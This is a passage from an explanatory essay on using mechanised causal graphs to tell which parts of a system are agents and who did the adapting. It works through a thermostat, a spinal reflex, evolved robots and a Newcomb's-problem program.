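The method relies on *mechanised causal graphs*. An ordinary causal graph has a node for each variable, such as the temperature of a room or whether the heating is on. A mechanised graph adds a second node for the mechanism that determines each variable. For a decision, the mechanism is the rule the agent follows, and for any other variable it is a set of probabilities. *Characterising Interventions in Causal Games* (2024) explains that an arrow runs from a variable's mechanism to an agent's rule if the agent's best rule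 depends on how that variable works. *Discovering Agents* gives one algorithm that finds these arrows by experiment and another that uses them to work out which variables are decisions.

Suppose an electrician rewires a heater so that switching it on cools the room. The thermostat still switches it on whenever the room gets cold. Its rule doesn't respond to how the heater works, so the graph has no arrow from the heater's wiring to the rule. But if the designer had known about the new wiring, they would have given the thermostat the opposite rule. A graph that includes the design stage therefore does have the arrow, because the designer fits the rule to the heater.

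A spinal reflex is similar. When a hand touches a hot stove, a signal through the spinal cord pulls it back before the person feels any pain. If pulling back made the burn worse, the hand would still jerk away. Natural selection might produce a different reflex over many generations, but that would be an adaptation by the lineage rather than the reflex. The person, however, can learn from one bad burn to keep that hand away from the stove.

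Flint describes a computer that sends out simple robots every day and builds the next day's robots to resemble the ones that collected the most. No robot plans anything, and it is hard to find a model of the world anywhere in the system. If the computer learned to predict how any robot would do and searched for the design with the best prediction, it would clearly have a model and a search, but the robots would be as simple as before. Someone who watched only the robots would see them adapt to new conditions from day to day, and might attribute the computer's understanding to them.

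*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) objects that the algorithm in *Discovering Agents* can find an agent in one drawing of a system and none in another, depending on whether the modeller includes the extra nodes, even though the two causal models are essentially the same. It also objects that the algorithm must assume some variables are utilities, and that it gives a yes-or-no answer about something that comes in degrees. The first objection is serious for anyone who wants a fact about which things are agents. But to work out who adapted, it helps to be able to draw the system with and without its maker and compare the results.

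*Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) uses the same kind of graph to distinguish the main decision theories. In Newcomb's problem, we can draw an arrow to the prediction from the agent's rule and none from its act. We then get the agent's table by changing only the act, and the designer's table by changing the rule.

The graph also shows that the one-line program relies on its maker for a fixed rule, even though its choice varies with p, which it receives as an input. If the transparent box held $800,000, taking one box would be better only if p were above 0.9, but the program would still switch to one box at p = 0.5005. Against a predictor with p = 0.8, it would take one box and average $800,000, when taking both would average $1,000,000. A longer program could read the amounts and calculate the threshold itself, so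 it would adapt to changes in the money as well as in the predictor. It would still rely on its maker for the formula, including the assumption that an agent should count its own act as evidence about what is in the opaque box.
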